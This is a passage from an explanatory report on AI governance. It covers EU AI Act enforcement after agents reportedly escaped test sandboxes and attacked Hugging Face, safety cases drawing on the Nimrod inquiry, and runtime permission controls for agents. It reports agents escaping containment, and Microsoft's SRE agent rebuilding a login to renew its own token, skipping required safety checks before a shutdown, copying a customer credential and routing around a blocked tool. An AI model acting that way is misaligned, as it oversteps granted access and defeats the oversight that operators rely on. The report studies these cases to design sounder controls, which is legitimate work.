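The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, as Fortune (2026) reported.

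Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Code carries less weight than a harmonised standard, because following it gives no presumption of conformity.

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires a Model Report for each new model with systemic risk. The developer must normally submit it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margin allowed, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The report includes supporting evidence, such as test results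 and descriptions of safeguards.

A Model Report on GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, would have had to state whether the case for release depended on the model's lack of long-range autonomy, and what would follow if that assumption failed. The developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under California's SB 53, but under the Code a regulator also receives the developer's reasoning and can question it. No notified body has to approve the model before release, although the Code generally requires independent outside evaluators to test it.

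The chapter's security rules call for working controls. The developer must specify which attackers it defends against, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. It must keep a register of where it stores the model's weights, encrypt the weights, and restrict and monitor access to them. The Code treats the model as a possible insider and suggests sandboxes to reduce the risk that the model copies its own weights out of the company.

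These rules mainly protect the model from theft. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could do their damage over an internet connection while the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. Such attacks fall under the Code's rules on loss of control and cyber offence, where the developer has more freedom to choose its safeguards.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The summer's test incidents raised the question of whether these duties apply to models still in testing. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

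On a plain reading, a hacking test of an unreleased model is outside the Act, even if the test goes badly wrong. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service.

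The structure of the Act supports him. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori calls the Act "product legislation" because it depends on events such as placing a product on the market. Gori sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to tests, though he does not conclude that tests are exempt.

The Commission disagrees with Scannell, but its representatives have given different reasons. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Article 55 partly supports this, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Adversarial tests would also be of little use if they could only be done after release. But a duty to manage risks from development doesn't clearly apply to a model that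 never goes on sale, such as an internal research model.

An unnamed Commission official argued more narrowly to Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide and has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

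This is a sensible policy but a weak reading of the text. The Act applies when a company places a model on the market, not when its agent breaks into a company that does business in the EU. The official's position would also make the same faulty sandbox lawful or unlawful depending on whose server the agent happened to find first.

Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which remains under the Act. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients would clearly qualify. The exception fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests poorly, because both companies had meant their tests to stay inside a simulation.

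Scannell's objection assumes that the models had not yet reached the EU market. The Commission's best argument may be that some of them had. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU when the test began, the exclusion for activity before release would not obviously cover Sol's part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could answer that it was testing an unreleased version without the usual filters. But the filters are separate software, and the Article 55 duties apply to the model.

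The Commission already seems to treat at least one test incident as reportable. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository for software written in Ruby. Soares, citing Euractiv, writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit an incident report required by the Act. If that is right, the exclusion can't cover everything that happens during a test.

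### The Commission's powers and the planned investigations

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

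These powers are an imperfect fit for incidents during testing, because a regulator can't recall a model that nobody has released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing restrictions can also say it has shut down the model and is using another. He would prefer measures that prevent the next incident, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems. Such limits would be a technical control imposed by a regulator, and they would suit these cases better than a recall.

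The AI Office began with requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. They covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

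On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission had wanted to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

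The Commission has not confirmed the plan. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Neither company had responded to Bloomberg when the report appeared. If the Commission fines either company, that company can challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice, which could then decide how far the exclusion for testing extends.

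## The Nimrod safety case and its use in AI

In the Model Report they send to the EU's AI Office, developers have to argue that a model's remaining risks are acceptable. Engineers in older industries call such an argument and its evidence a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

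A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a dangerous system. A reactor's operator, for example, has to show that it is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. But an operator can complete the paperwork without showing that the system is safe. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

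### Who wrote the Nimrod case and who signed it

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air when its crew received a fire warning, and six minutes later the aircraft exploded (Haddon-Cave, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, 2013). The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic extinguisher. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct at about 400 degrees. The manufacturers had created this danger in stages. They fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot ductwork in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

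From September 2002, military regulations required a safety case for aircraft like the Nimrod. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team was the customer and carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE had only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team also signed it off, then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

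Somebody had recorded and numbered the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. The project team didn't act on it partly because the team had given the task to a fairly junior person without proper supervision, and nobody there had read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ had never clarified its role. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have objected, but Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few of them knew the safety case existed.

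Nearly everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out that anyone judging the space shuttle by its past incidents could have called it safe the day before the Challenger disaster. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, but nobody reconsidered the safety case. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 percent at the time, and Haddon-Cave thought this had made safety a lower priority.

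BAE accepted "full responsibility" for failings in its own procedures and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). Haddon-Cave also held the project team substantially responsible and QinetiQ partly responsible. Despite this "problem of many hands", he found enough evidence to criticise ten people by name.

### Who should own the risk

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but take them back from contractors. Each type of aircraft would have one concise "Risk Case", kept current for as long as the aircraft flew. A new, independent regulator would own it, and front-line crews and engineers would help write it. The ministry would also name three "duty holders" for each area of military flying (one at the top, one in the operating command and one in the unit) so that a particular person always answered for the risk.

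In December 2009 Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, by the External Audit Panel of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), reports that the ministry changed some of them when it carried them out. The duty holders own the safety case while an aircraft is in service, and the MAA, as regulator, audits it. This is probably the better arrangement, because a regulator that owned the case would have to judge its own work. Haddon-Cave also insisted that regulation must be independent of operation.

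He had also wanted the regulator to take over the decision to release an aircraft type into service. The ministry refused and left that decision with senior officers in each of the armed forces, who are separate from the people who manage daily flying. But the MAA must fully assure a new type before these officers first release it. In 2012 the audit panel still thought it might need to be clearer who owned a safety case during design and in operation.

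### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a common notation with three main parts. A *claim* is a statement about the system, such as "this agent cannot reach the internet". *Evidence* is whatever supports a claim directly, such as a test result or a log. An *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough to support a broader claim.

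A safety case relies mainly on two kinds of argument. In a *decomposition*, the author splits a claim into parts and supports each one, assuming that the list of parts is complete. In a *substitution*, the author supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another, assuming that the two are similar enough. For example, the author might treat a score on practice tasks as a sign of ability in real attacks. The author writes each *assumption* beside the argument that needs it, along with any *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail.

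Suppose a developer hires a testing company to run hacking tests on a new agent, and the two want to support the claim "this agent cannot reach the internet". They first have to specify the agent's version, its tools, and the machines it will run on. They can then break the claim into parts, one for each route the agent might take to the internet. It might connect directly from its own machine, go through another system that is online, or change the settings that keep it offline.

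| Narrower claim | Evidence from the model's tests | Evidence only the operator of the machines can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine has no direct connection | Almost none, since any agent that can run commands can request a web page | Firewall settings, and a dated log of failed connection attempts from that machine |
| No system the agent can use will pass its traffic on | Supervised attempts by the agent to find such a system | A full list of the systems it can reach, and what each of them connects to |
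| The agent cannot change the network settings | Scores on finding and exploiting software flaws, and supervised attempts to escape | The credentials stored on the machine, their scope, and records of security updates |

The developer can run the model's tests without seeing the machines, but it would then have no evidence for the first claim and only part of the evidence it needs for the other two.

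The example also rests on at least three assumptions: the list of routes is complete, nobody has changed the network since the operator tested it, and the agent is not much better at hacking than the version in the escape attempts. The operator can check whether the network has changed, but only the developer knows whether it has swapped in a stronger model. A reviewer looking for defeaters would probably start with any server the agent uses to install software, because OpenAI's agents took control of such a server before they attacked Hugging Face.

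### The 2024 template for cyber inability

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They distinguish three arguments that a model won't cause harm. An *inability* argument is that the model couldn't cause harm even without safeguards. A *control* argument is that the safeguards prevent it, and a *trustworthiness* argument is that the model could cause harm but reliably won't. The claim about the internet is a control claim, which is why the operator's evidence matters so much.

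The template is for an inability argument, which the researchers chose because it was the simplest and best understood. Its main claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if its developer releases it. The developer supports this in three steps:

1. It identifies the easiest ways the model could help an attacker, for instance by helping someone without technical training to find flaws in the software of a power grid. If the model can't help with these, it is unlikely to help with anything harder.
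2. It chooses practice tasks that stand in for each danger, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and explains why success at them would indicate real ability.
3. It tests the model on the tasks, alone or with human help. The results should show that the model doesn't raise an attacker to the next level of skill, for example from untrained person to cybersecurity apprentice.

This works only for kinds of attack the developer can foresee. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues relied on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case. Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the template attaches evidence to a claim without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

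The template's creators called it a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety, and thought that a full case, covering every risk over a system's whole life, was not yet feasible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a broader inability argument, in which the developer shows that a model stays below a series of "red lines", and included a similar warning.

An inability argument stops working once the developer can no longer rule out the ability, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer then needs a control or trustworthiness argument. AISI's researchers have since sketched a safety case based on control.

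### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. Anthropic recommends in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that developers of advanced models "make a strong argument" for safety at each of several thresholds. One threshold concerns models with enough access and skill to sabotage the work of people who rely on them. While that danger is only plausible, a fairly simple argument that the model's abilities are limited may be enough. As the danger grows, Anthropic expects developers to add restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive.

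These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but the change weakens the burden of proof. Instead of promising to stop if safeguards are inadequate, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports with its reasoning about whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

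Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under the new policy. METR examined the part on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic considered this risk very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Anthropic was using AI research as a substitute for other fields, on the assumption that it was an early indicator for them. METR thought the assumption was likely correct but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly.

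The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers criticise it in some detail:

- The lowest answer to the key question was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.
- The introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether to rule out the next capability level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
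- Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and one of them never directly answered the question.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. It also noticed a gap in the argument. Ruling out full automation is not enough, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction.

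METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The evidence from public use could not have been available to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

### Whether a reviewer can block a release

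METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, after Opus 4.6 was released, so the review could not have delayed the release. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it, and it made no redactions. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. This makes it harder for the company to pick a friendly reviewer, but the reviewer still has no say over the release.

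OpenAI's framework and the EU's Code of Practice also don't let an outside reviewer block a release. Developers therefore have to argue that their systems are safe, but they also decide whether the argument succeeds. Anthropic's own policy suggests that third parties should ideally make that judgment. British military aviation has come closer to this since the Nimrod reforms, because officers need the regulator's assurance before they release a new aircraft type.

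### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Haddon-Cave complained that the people who wrote bad safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe, and that auditors checked the process instead of the substance. He said consultants padded the documents to justify their invoices and add a "thud factor". He also cited the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who warned that complicated diagrams of claims and evidence can make writers and readers overconfident.

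Some AI safety researchers have similar doubts. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence, while Bowen and colleagues fear that a developer could stop testing once it had one convincing argument. Anthropic's survey gives this worry some support, since the company told employees which conclusion their answers might help it reach.

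Feakins and colleagues reply that such criticisms apply to safety cases done badly. In established practice, engineers begin the case during design and revise it until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". In their view, AI developers too often test a finished model, fail to find a problem and call that a safety case.

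They are right about the timing, but the reply is a little too convenient, because anyone can blame a failed safety case on poor execution. The Nimrod safety case involved a contractor, a customer and an independent adviser, which is more outside scrutiny than most AI models get. If a method fails whenever people are busy and confident, the method is also flawed.

A better defence is that a written argument gives critics something definite to dispute. METR could object to Anthropic's use of AI research as an indicator for other fields because Anthropic had stated that step in its argument. Given only test results, METR would have had to guess how the company got from them to its conclusion. Even the Nimrod case partly offered this benefit, since anyone who read BAE's reports could have found that hazard H73 was still open.

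Exposing a gap achieves little, however, if nobody has to close it. The notation described by Goemans and colleagues records assumptions but not who is responsible for each. The ministry had to add duty holders separately, and AI developers would need to do the same. For the agent that cannot reach the internet, the operator's network administrator could be responsible for the assumption that nobody has changed the network. After any change, the case would lapse, and the tests would stop until the administrator had tried the connection again.

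A safety case also needs someone whose job is to argue against it. One proposal would have reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, partly because the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But Haddon-Cave proposed his Risk Case as a replacement for the safety case, not as an opposing document, and the ministry mainly rejected the name. It adopted his definition for military aircraft, which requires the author to give "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The ministry's decision is therefore weak evidence against giving a second team the time and access to try to prove the safety case wrong.

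## Turning written rules into enforced permissions

If a safety case relies on an agent being unable to reach the internet, it needs evidence that something blocks the connection. Companies often start with a written rule but no software that applies it. Someone then has to work out what the rule means for a particular agent and whether software can enforce it.

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes a method for turning written rules into enforced permissions. Koch points out that a company can satisfy a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 while its agent runs without meaningful technical limits.

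### A rule with seven fields

Koch's example is a procurement agent that searches vendors' catalogues, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. The company has five rules for it, including that only approved vendors may receive orders, a person must approve any purchase above 5,000 euros, and the ranking of suppliers should remain fair.

The method turns each rule into a record with seven fields. Koch fills in the whole record only for the vendor rule, and the other two columns below follow the same pattern:

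| Field | Approved vendors only | Approval above 5,000 euros | Fair supplier ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Procurement agent | Procurement agent | Procurement agent |
| Action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order | Rank the suppliers |
| Resource | Vendor record | Purchase order | List of quotes |
| Condition | The vendor is on the approved list | The total is above 5,000 euros | The ranking is unfair, but by what test? |
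| Decision | Allow or deny | Pass to a person | Unclear |
| Evidence | Signed record of the decision | Approval log with names and times | Periodic audit report |
| Owner | Procurement department | Procurement department | Procurement department |

A decision can also be to rewrite the action or only log it. The owner is responsible for the rule, a detail that the usual notation for safety cases leaves out.

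Koch then scores whether a machine can enforce the rule while the agent is running. A rule suits a runtime check if:

- the company has to prevent the harm before the action takes effect
- software can observe the relevant facts beforehand
- someone can write the rule precisely
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgment
- a mistake would be hard to undo
- logs can clearly show what the control did

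The vendor rule does well on all six. Software can look up the vendor before the order goes out, and the vendor is either on the list or not. The approval rule does well too, because the order has a total and software can hold the order until a person releases it.

Finally, Koch assigns each rule to the system's design, a runtime check, later review, or some combination. The vendor rule uses both the design and a runtime check. The agent sees only a directory of approved vendors, and software checks the vendor's number again before it creates the order. Koch expects runtime checks to work best when the design has already narrowed what the agent can do.

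### Why fairness resists a runtime check

Suppose the agent ranks a local firm third because its quote is 4 percent above the cheapest. Software can compare the prices, but it can't judge whether faster delivery should have outweighed the difference. It also can't tell from one ranking whether the agent has placed small firms near the bottom all year. Koch considers "fair" too open-ended to encode safely as a check before each action. The company should instead design the ranking method carefully, audit the results periodically and have people review exceptions.

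A company could enforce a narrower rule, such as hiding each supplier's country from the agent. That might help, but a log entry reading "fairness check passed" would then mean only that the agent had not seen the suppliers' countries. Koch uses the term *policy fidelity* for whether a control preserves the original aim's meaning or reduces it to a misleading shortcut.

Periodic tests can get closer to the original aim. Paul and Nandy's *Governance-as-Code* turns parts of the EU AI Act into automatic checks. They sent an advisory chatbot 500 queries that varied only in what they implied about the user, such as age or income. The answers differed significantly on three of eight measured features, most strongly in how they framed risk and how firmly they made recommendations. An auditor of the procurement agent could similarly submit the same quotes twice with the suppliers' names swapped.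 Paul and Nandy acknowledge that such tests miss any bias they don't measure.

Koch did not test the method on a real agent, and relied on public summaries of the ISO standards instead of their full text. It is unclear whether two teams would score the same rule alike. The method is probably most useful early in a project, when a field that nobody can fill in is a good reason not to promise a runtime check.

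### Policy Cards

Once a company has chosen its runtime checks, it has to write them in a form that software can read. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a standard file for this. A model card describes a model, whereas a Policy Card sets out what one deployed agent may do. It has ten sections:

- the card's name, version, owner and dates
- its scope, including the application and the jurisdiction
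- the laws and policies that apply
- controls, which are the rules for particular actions
- obligations, such as recording a customer's consent
- monitoring, including what to log and how long to keep it
- performance targets, and failures that trigger an immediate review
- the procedure for changing the card
- links to standards and laws
- references to other documents, such as the model card

Each control resembles Koch's record and specifies an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. In Mavračić's banking example, an agent may pay up to £2,000 if the customer has passed an identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee isn't new and a few other conditions hold. A person must approve a payment with a higher risk score, or one of £1,000 or more to a new payee. The agent may never pay someone on a sanctions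 list.

Precise rules can still leave gaps or conflict with each other. An otherwise safe £500 payment to a new payee matches none of the three rules Mavračić prints, because the "allow" rule excludes new payees and escalation starts at £1,000. A payment with both a high risk score and a sanctions match fits two rules with different effects. The full card may settle both cases, but the checks in Mavračić's validator would not detect either problem.

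The validator is a program that tests whether a card is complete and consistent. It rejects a card with a missing section, an end date before its start date, or logs that expire before the next review. A company can run it automatically before each release and block the release if the card fails.

A card can also contain exceptions, each with an approver, a reason and a time limit. In a medical example, a remote clinic can override a rule for 12 hours if two people approve. The time limit keeps an exception from becoming the normal rule, but only if the software that applies the card checks the limit.

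### A card that the model reads

Mavračić writes that a Policy Card "sits with" the agent, which could mean two things. If the company puts the card in the model's prompt, the card is an instruction, like the safety rules that the agent at PocketOS quoted after breaking them. If separate software reads the card and refuses forbidden payments, the card is part of a technical control.

In one passage of *Policy Cards*, gateways between the agent and outside services enforce the rules, but in another, the agent itself "enforces the card". Mavračić expects two agents with the same model and different cards to behave differently, but reports no experiment that measured this. He leaves for future work the conversion of cards into rules for existing policy engines, programs that decide whether to permit a requested action. A company that adopts the format as published therefore still has to connect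 it to something that can refuse an action.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may misinterpret a policy or follow only part of it, even after reading it, because the model's reasoning varies. The security framework A2AS relies mainly on the model to apply its policies, and its developers acknowledge this problem, which they call "security reasoning drift".

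The direct payment test suggested for the expense assistant would show which arrangement a company has. Even when separate software enforces the card, showing it to the model is useful because an agent that knows its limits wastes less time on requests that will fail. Using one file for both purposes also makes the instructions and the enforced rules less likely to diverge.

### Checks before release and before each action

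Paul and Nandy wrote software that mainly checks a system against rules before release and watches for changes afterwards. Joshi and colleagues wrote software that checks each action against rules just before the action takes effect.

| Project | What it produced | How its creators tried it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Cards (Mavračić) | A file format and a validator | Sample cards for banking, medical triage and military planning | The cards passed the validator |
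| Governance-as-Code (Paul and Nandy) | 43 automatic checks in six modules | An advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing text | The checks matched all 12 findings of manual audits, and the chatbot's audit took 18 hours instead of 72 |
| Deontic Policies (Joshi and colleagues) | A prototype policy engine outside the model | Example policies, with simulated credential checks | Each decision took under 10 milliseconds on one machine |

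Paul and Nandy's result is encouraging, but it covers only two systems. They don't report how many false alarms the checks raised, or whether they wrote the checks before they knew what the auditors had found. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged, so most of the time saved came from collecting evidence automatically. Paul and Nandy warn that passing the checks certifies only that a system meets the criteria someone encoded.

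They also offer a way to put a number on the "appropriate" robustness that the Act requires. The provider declares three figures: the success rate it claimed in its technical documentation, the largest drop it will tolerate, and a minimum based on a published benchmark or standard. The required rate is then:

required rate = the higher of (minimum) and (claimed rate − tolerated drop)

If a provider claims that its agent resists 95 percent of test attacks, allows a drop of 3 points and sets a minimum of 90 percent, the agent must resist at least 92 percent. If the provider claimed only 80 percent, the agent would still have to reach 90. The minimum is therefore the main safeguard against a provider that claims too little, and an auditor should examine most closely how the provider chose it. But the minimum is at least in the record, where the auditor can dispute it.

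Joshi and colleagues use *deontic logic*, the logic of permission and duty. Their software intercepts each action and reduces it to an actor, an action and a resource. It permits the action only if a rule allows it, and refuses if there is an error, a timeout or a missing rule. It would therefore refuse the £500 payment that fell between the bank's rules. Rule authors can also rank one rule above another, which would settle whether to allow the risky payment to someone on a sanctions list.

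The engine can also attach duties to a permission. In one example, an agent needs a treasury officer's approval for a high-value payment, and must then report the payment to US financial authorities within 15 days unless the customer is exempt. Joshi and colleagues argue that common policy languages such as Rego and Cedar cannot directly express such duties, although policy writers can build workarounds.

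The engine enforces a duty less firmly than a prohibition. It refuses a forbidden payment whatever the model does, but it relies on the agent to file the report. It adds a reminder to the result the agent receives, tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the deadline passes. For a duty this predictable, having ordinary software file the report would be safer.

The engine has not run in a production system, and Joshi and colleagues call their speed measurements preliminary. If the speed holds up, delay is a poor reason to leave out such checks, though fast checks can still enforce the wrong rules.

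### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has built this kind of separation into Azure SRE Agent, a product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe how they and their Microsoft colleagues rebuilt the agent after a year in production.

Several mistakes, none involving an attacker, led to the new design. In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of its own control software, reconstructed the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens. In another case, the agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled one it remembered.

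Microsoft concluded that an agent can bypass any control it can inspect or change, so the company moved the controls out of reach. When the agent wants to upload code to GitHub, for example, the request now goes through these steps:

1. The model runs in a trusted environment and requests the upload.
2. The command runs in a sandbox, a small virtual machine whose outgoing connections all pass through a proxy.
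3. The upload program asks for a credential and receives a placeholder, which works once, for this operation and this destination only.
4. The proxy checks the request against the placeholder. If they match, it inserts a real, short-lived credential and sends the request on.

The agent can use the credential without possessing it. The role of the person instructing the agent determines which tools, data and credentials the sandbox can use, so a junior employee can't use the agent's broader permissions.

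When the article appeared in August 2026, the agent could read data freely, a person had to approve every change, and software blocked deletions. Microsoft considers this safe but crude, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one. Microsoft is building a separate guard that would score each change by its operation, target and supporting evidence, and let low-risk changes through.

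This would bring back some of the uncertainty that the rest of the design removes, especially if a model does the scoring. Koch cites WebGuard, a 2025 study in which leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60 percent of high-risk actions on websites. Newer models may well do better, but a company would need to measure that before removing the human approval.

Microsoft's documents are not fully consistent about the approval rule. Its security overview describes a Review mode, in which a person approves changes, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent uses its own identity directly. The overview and the article may describe different versions or settings, but a customer who read only the article could wrongly assume that every change needs approval. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a firmer limit. Customers can choose a "Reader" level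 when they create the agent, and a Reader agent has to ask a person for temporary extra permissions before it changes anything.

The proxy can't protect a password or token stored in an ordinary file, like the one at PocketOS, because the agent receives the secret as data. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's credential in a code repository, copied it into its report and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes recognised secrets before the model sees them.

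The article contains no figures on how often the new controls have stopped a harmful action, and no results from outside testers. Microsoft admits to gaps that it recently closed, including one that let the agent carry out an action blocked in one tool by using another channel. A tester therefore has to try every route to a forbidden result, because a block on one route is weak evidence that the others are blocked.

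### Enforcing the wrong rule

All of these systems depend on somebody translating the written rule correctly. Suppose an engineer implements the 5,000-euro rule by checking the total of each order. The procurement agent needs goods worth 9,000 euros and places two orders of 4,500 with the same vendor. The software allows both, and the logs show that the control worked as designed, but the procurement department would consider the rule broken.

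Koch recommends asking whether a control can take earlier actions into account. Here the software would have to add up recent orders, but the written rule doesn't specify whether "recent" means a day or a year. The engineer shouldn't decide that alone, which is a good reason for the record to name an owner.

The people who understand a rule often can't read the code that enforces it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing policies for their engine takes expertise in both governance and logic. They suggest that a language model could draft the policies and formal verification could check them. Verification can prove that code matches a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement matches what the company meant. As a simpler safeguard, the rule's owner can write a few example orders with the correct decisions, including a split purchase, and engineers can test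 the code against them after every change.

### A policy file with no effect

A correct policy can also fail because the software never applies it. Companies that use Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, can use a file called managed-settings.json to limit which plugins developers install and whether they can bypass approval prompts. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), the file overrides developers' own settings for the options it supports. Copilot fetches the file when a developer signs in and refreshes it every hour.

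On 25 September 2026 GitHub released a validator for this file. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, published by Convective, a consultancy that sells AI services, quotes GitHub's explanation that badly formed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". Convective adds that the company gets no warning when this happens. That claim goes beyond the quotation, but companies would have less need for a separate validator if such errors were obvious.

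An invalid policy file is especially dangerous when the software keeps running without it, because developers can keep working and have no reason to report a problem. If the software needs a valid policy to act, as the engine by Joshi and colleagues does, the same typing error stops everyone's work and somebody fixes it quickly. Stopping is inconvenient, but it's better than continuing without a policy when an agent can delete data or spend money.

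A valid policy file may still not apply everywhere. Copilot runs in several programs and in the cloud, and GitHub says coverage for cloud sessions "currently varies between environments". GitHub also calls any program outside the policy "a gap". For Claude Code, Anthropic advises administrators to confirm that the policy has taken effect on one machine before installing it on the rest.

Convective also recommends having the agent try to open a forbidden folder, reach a blocked website and use a credential it shouldn't have. A script can repeat these attempts after every update. This is the most convincing check because a failed attempt shows that something enforced the rules, whereas a status page only shows which rules the program has loaded.

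### Drift after launch

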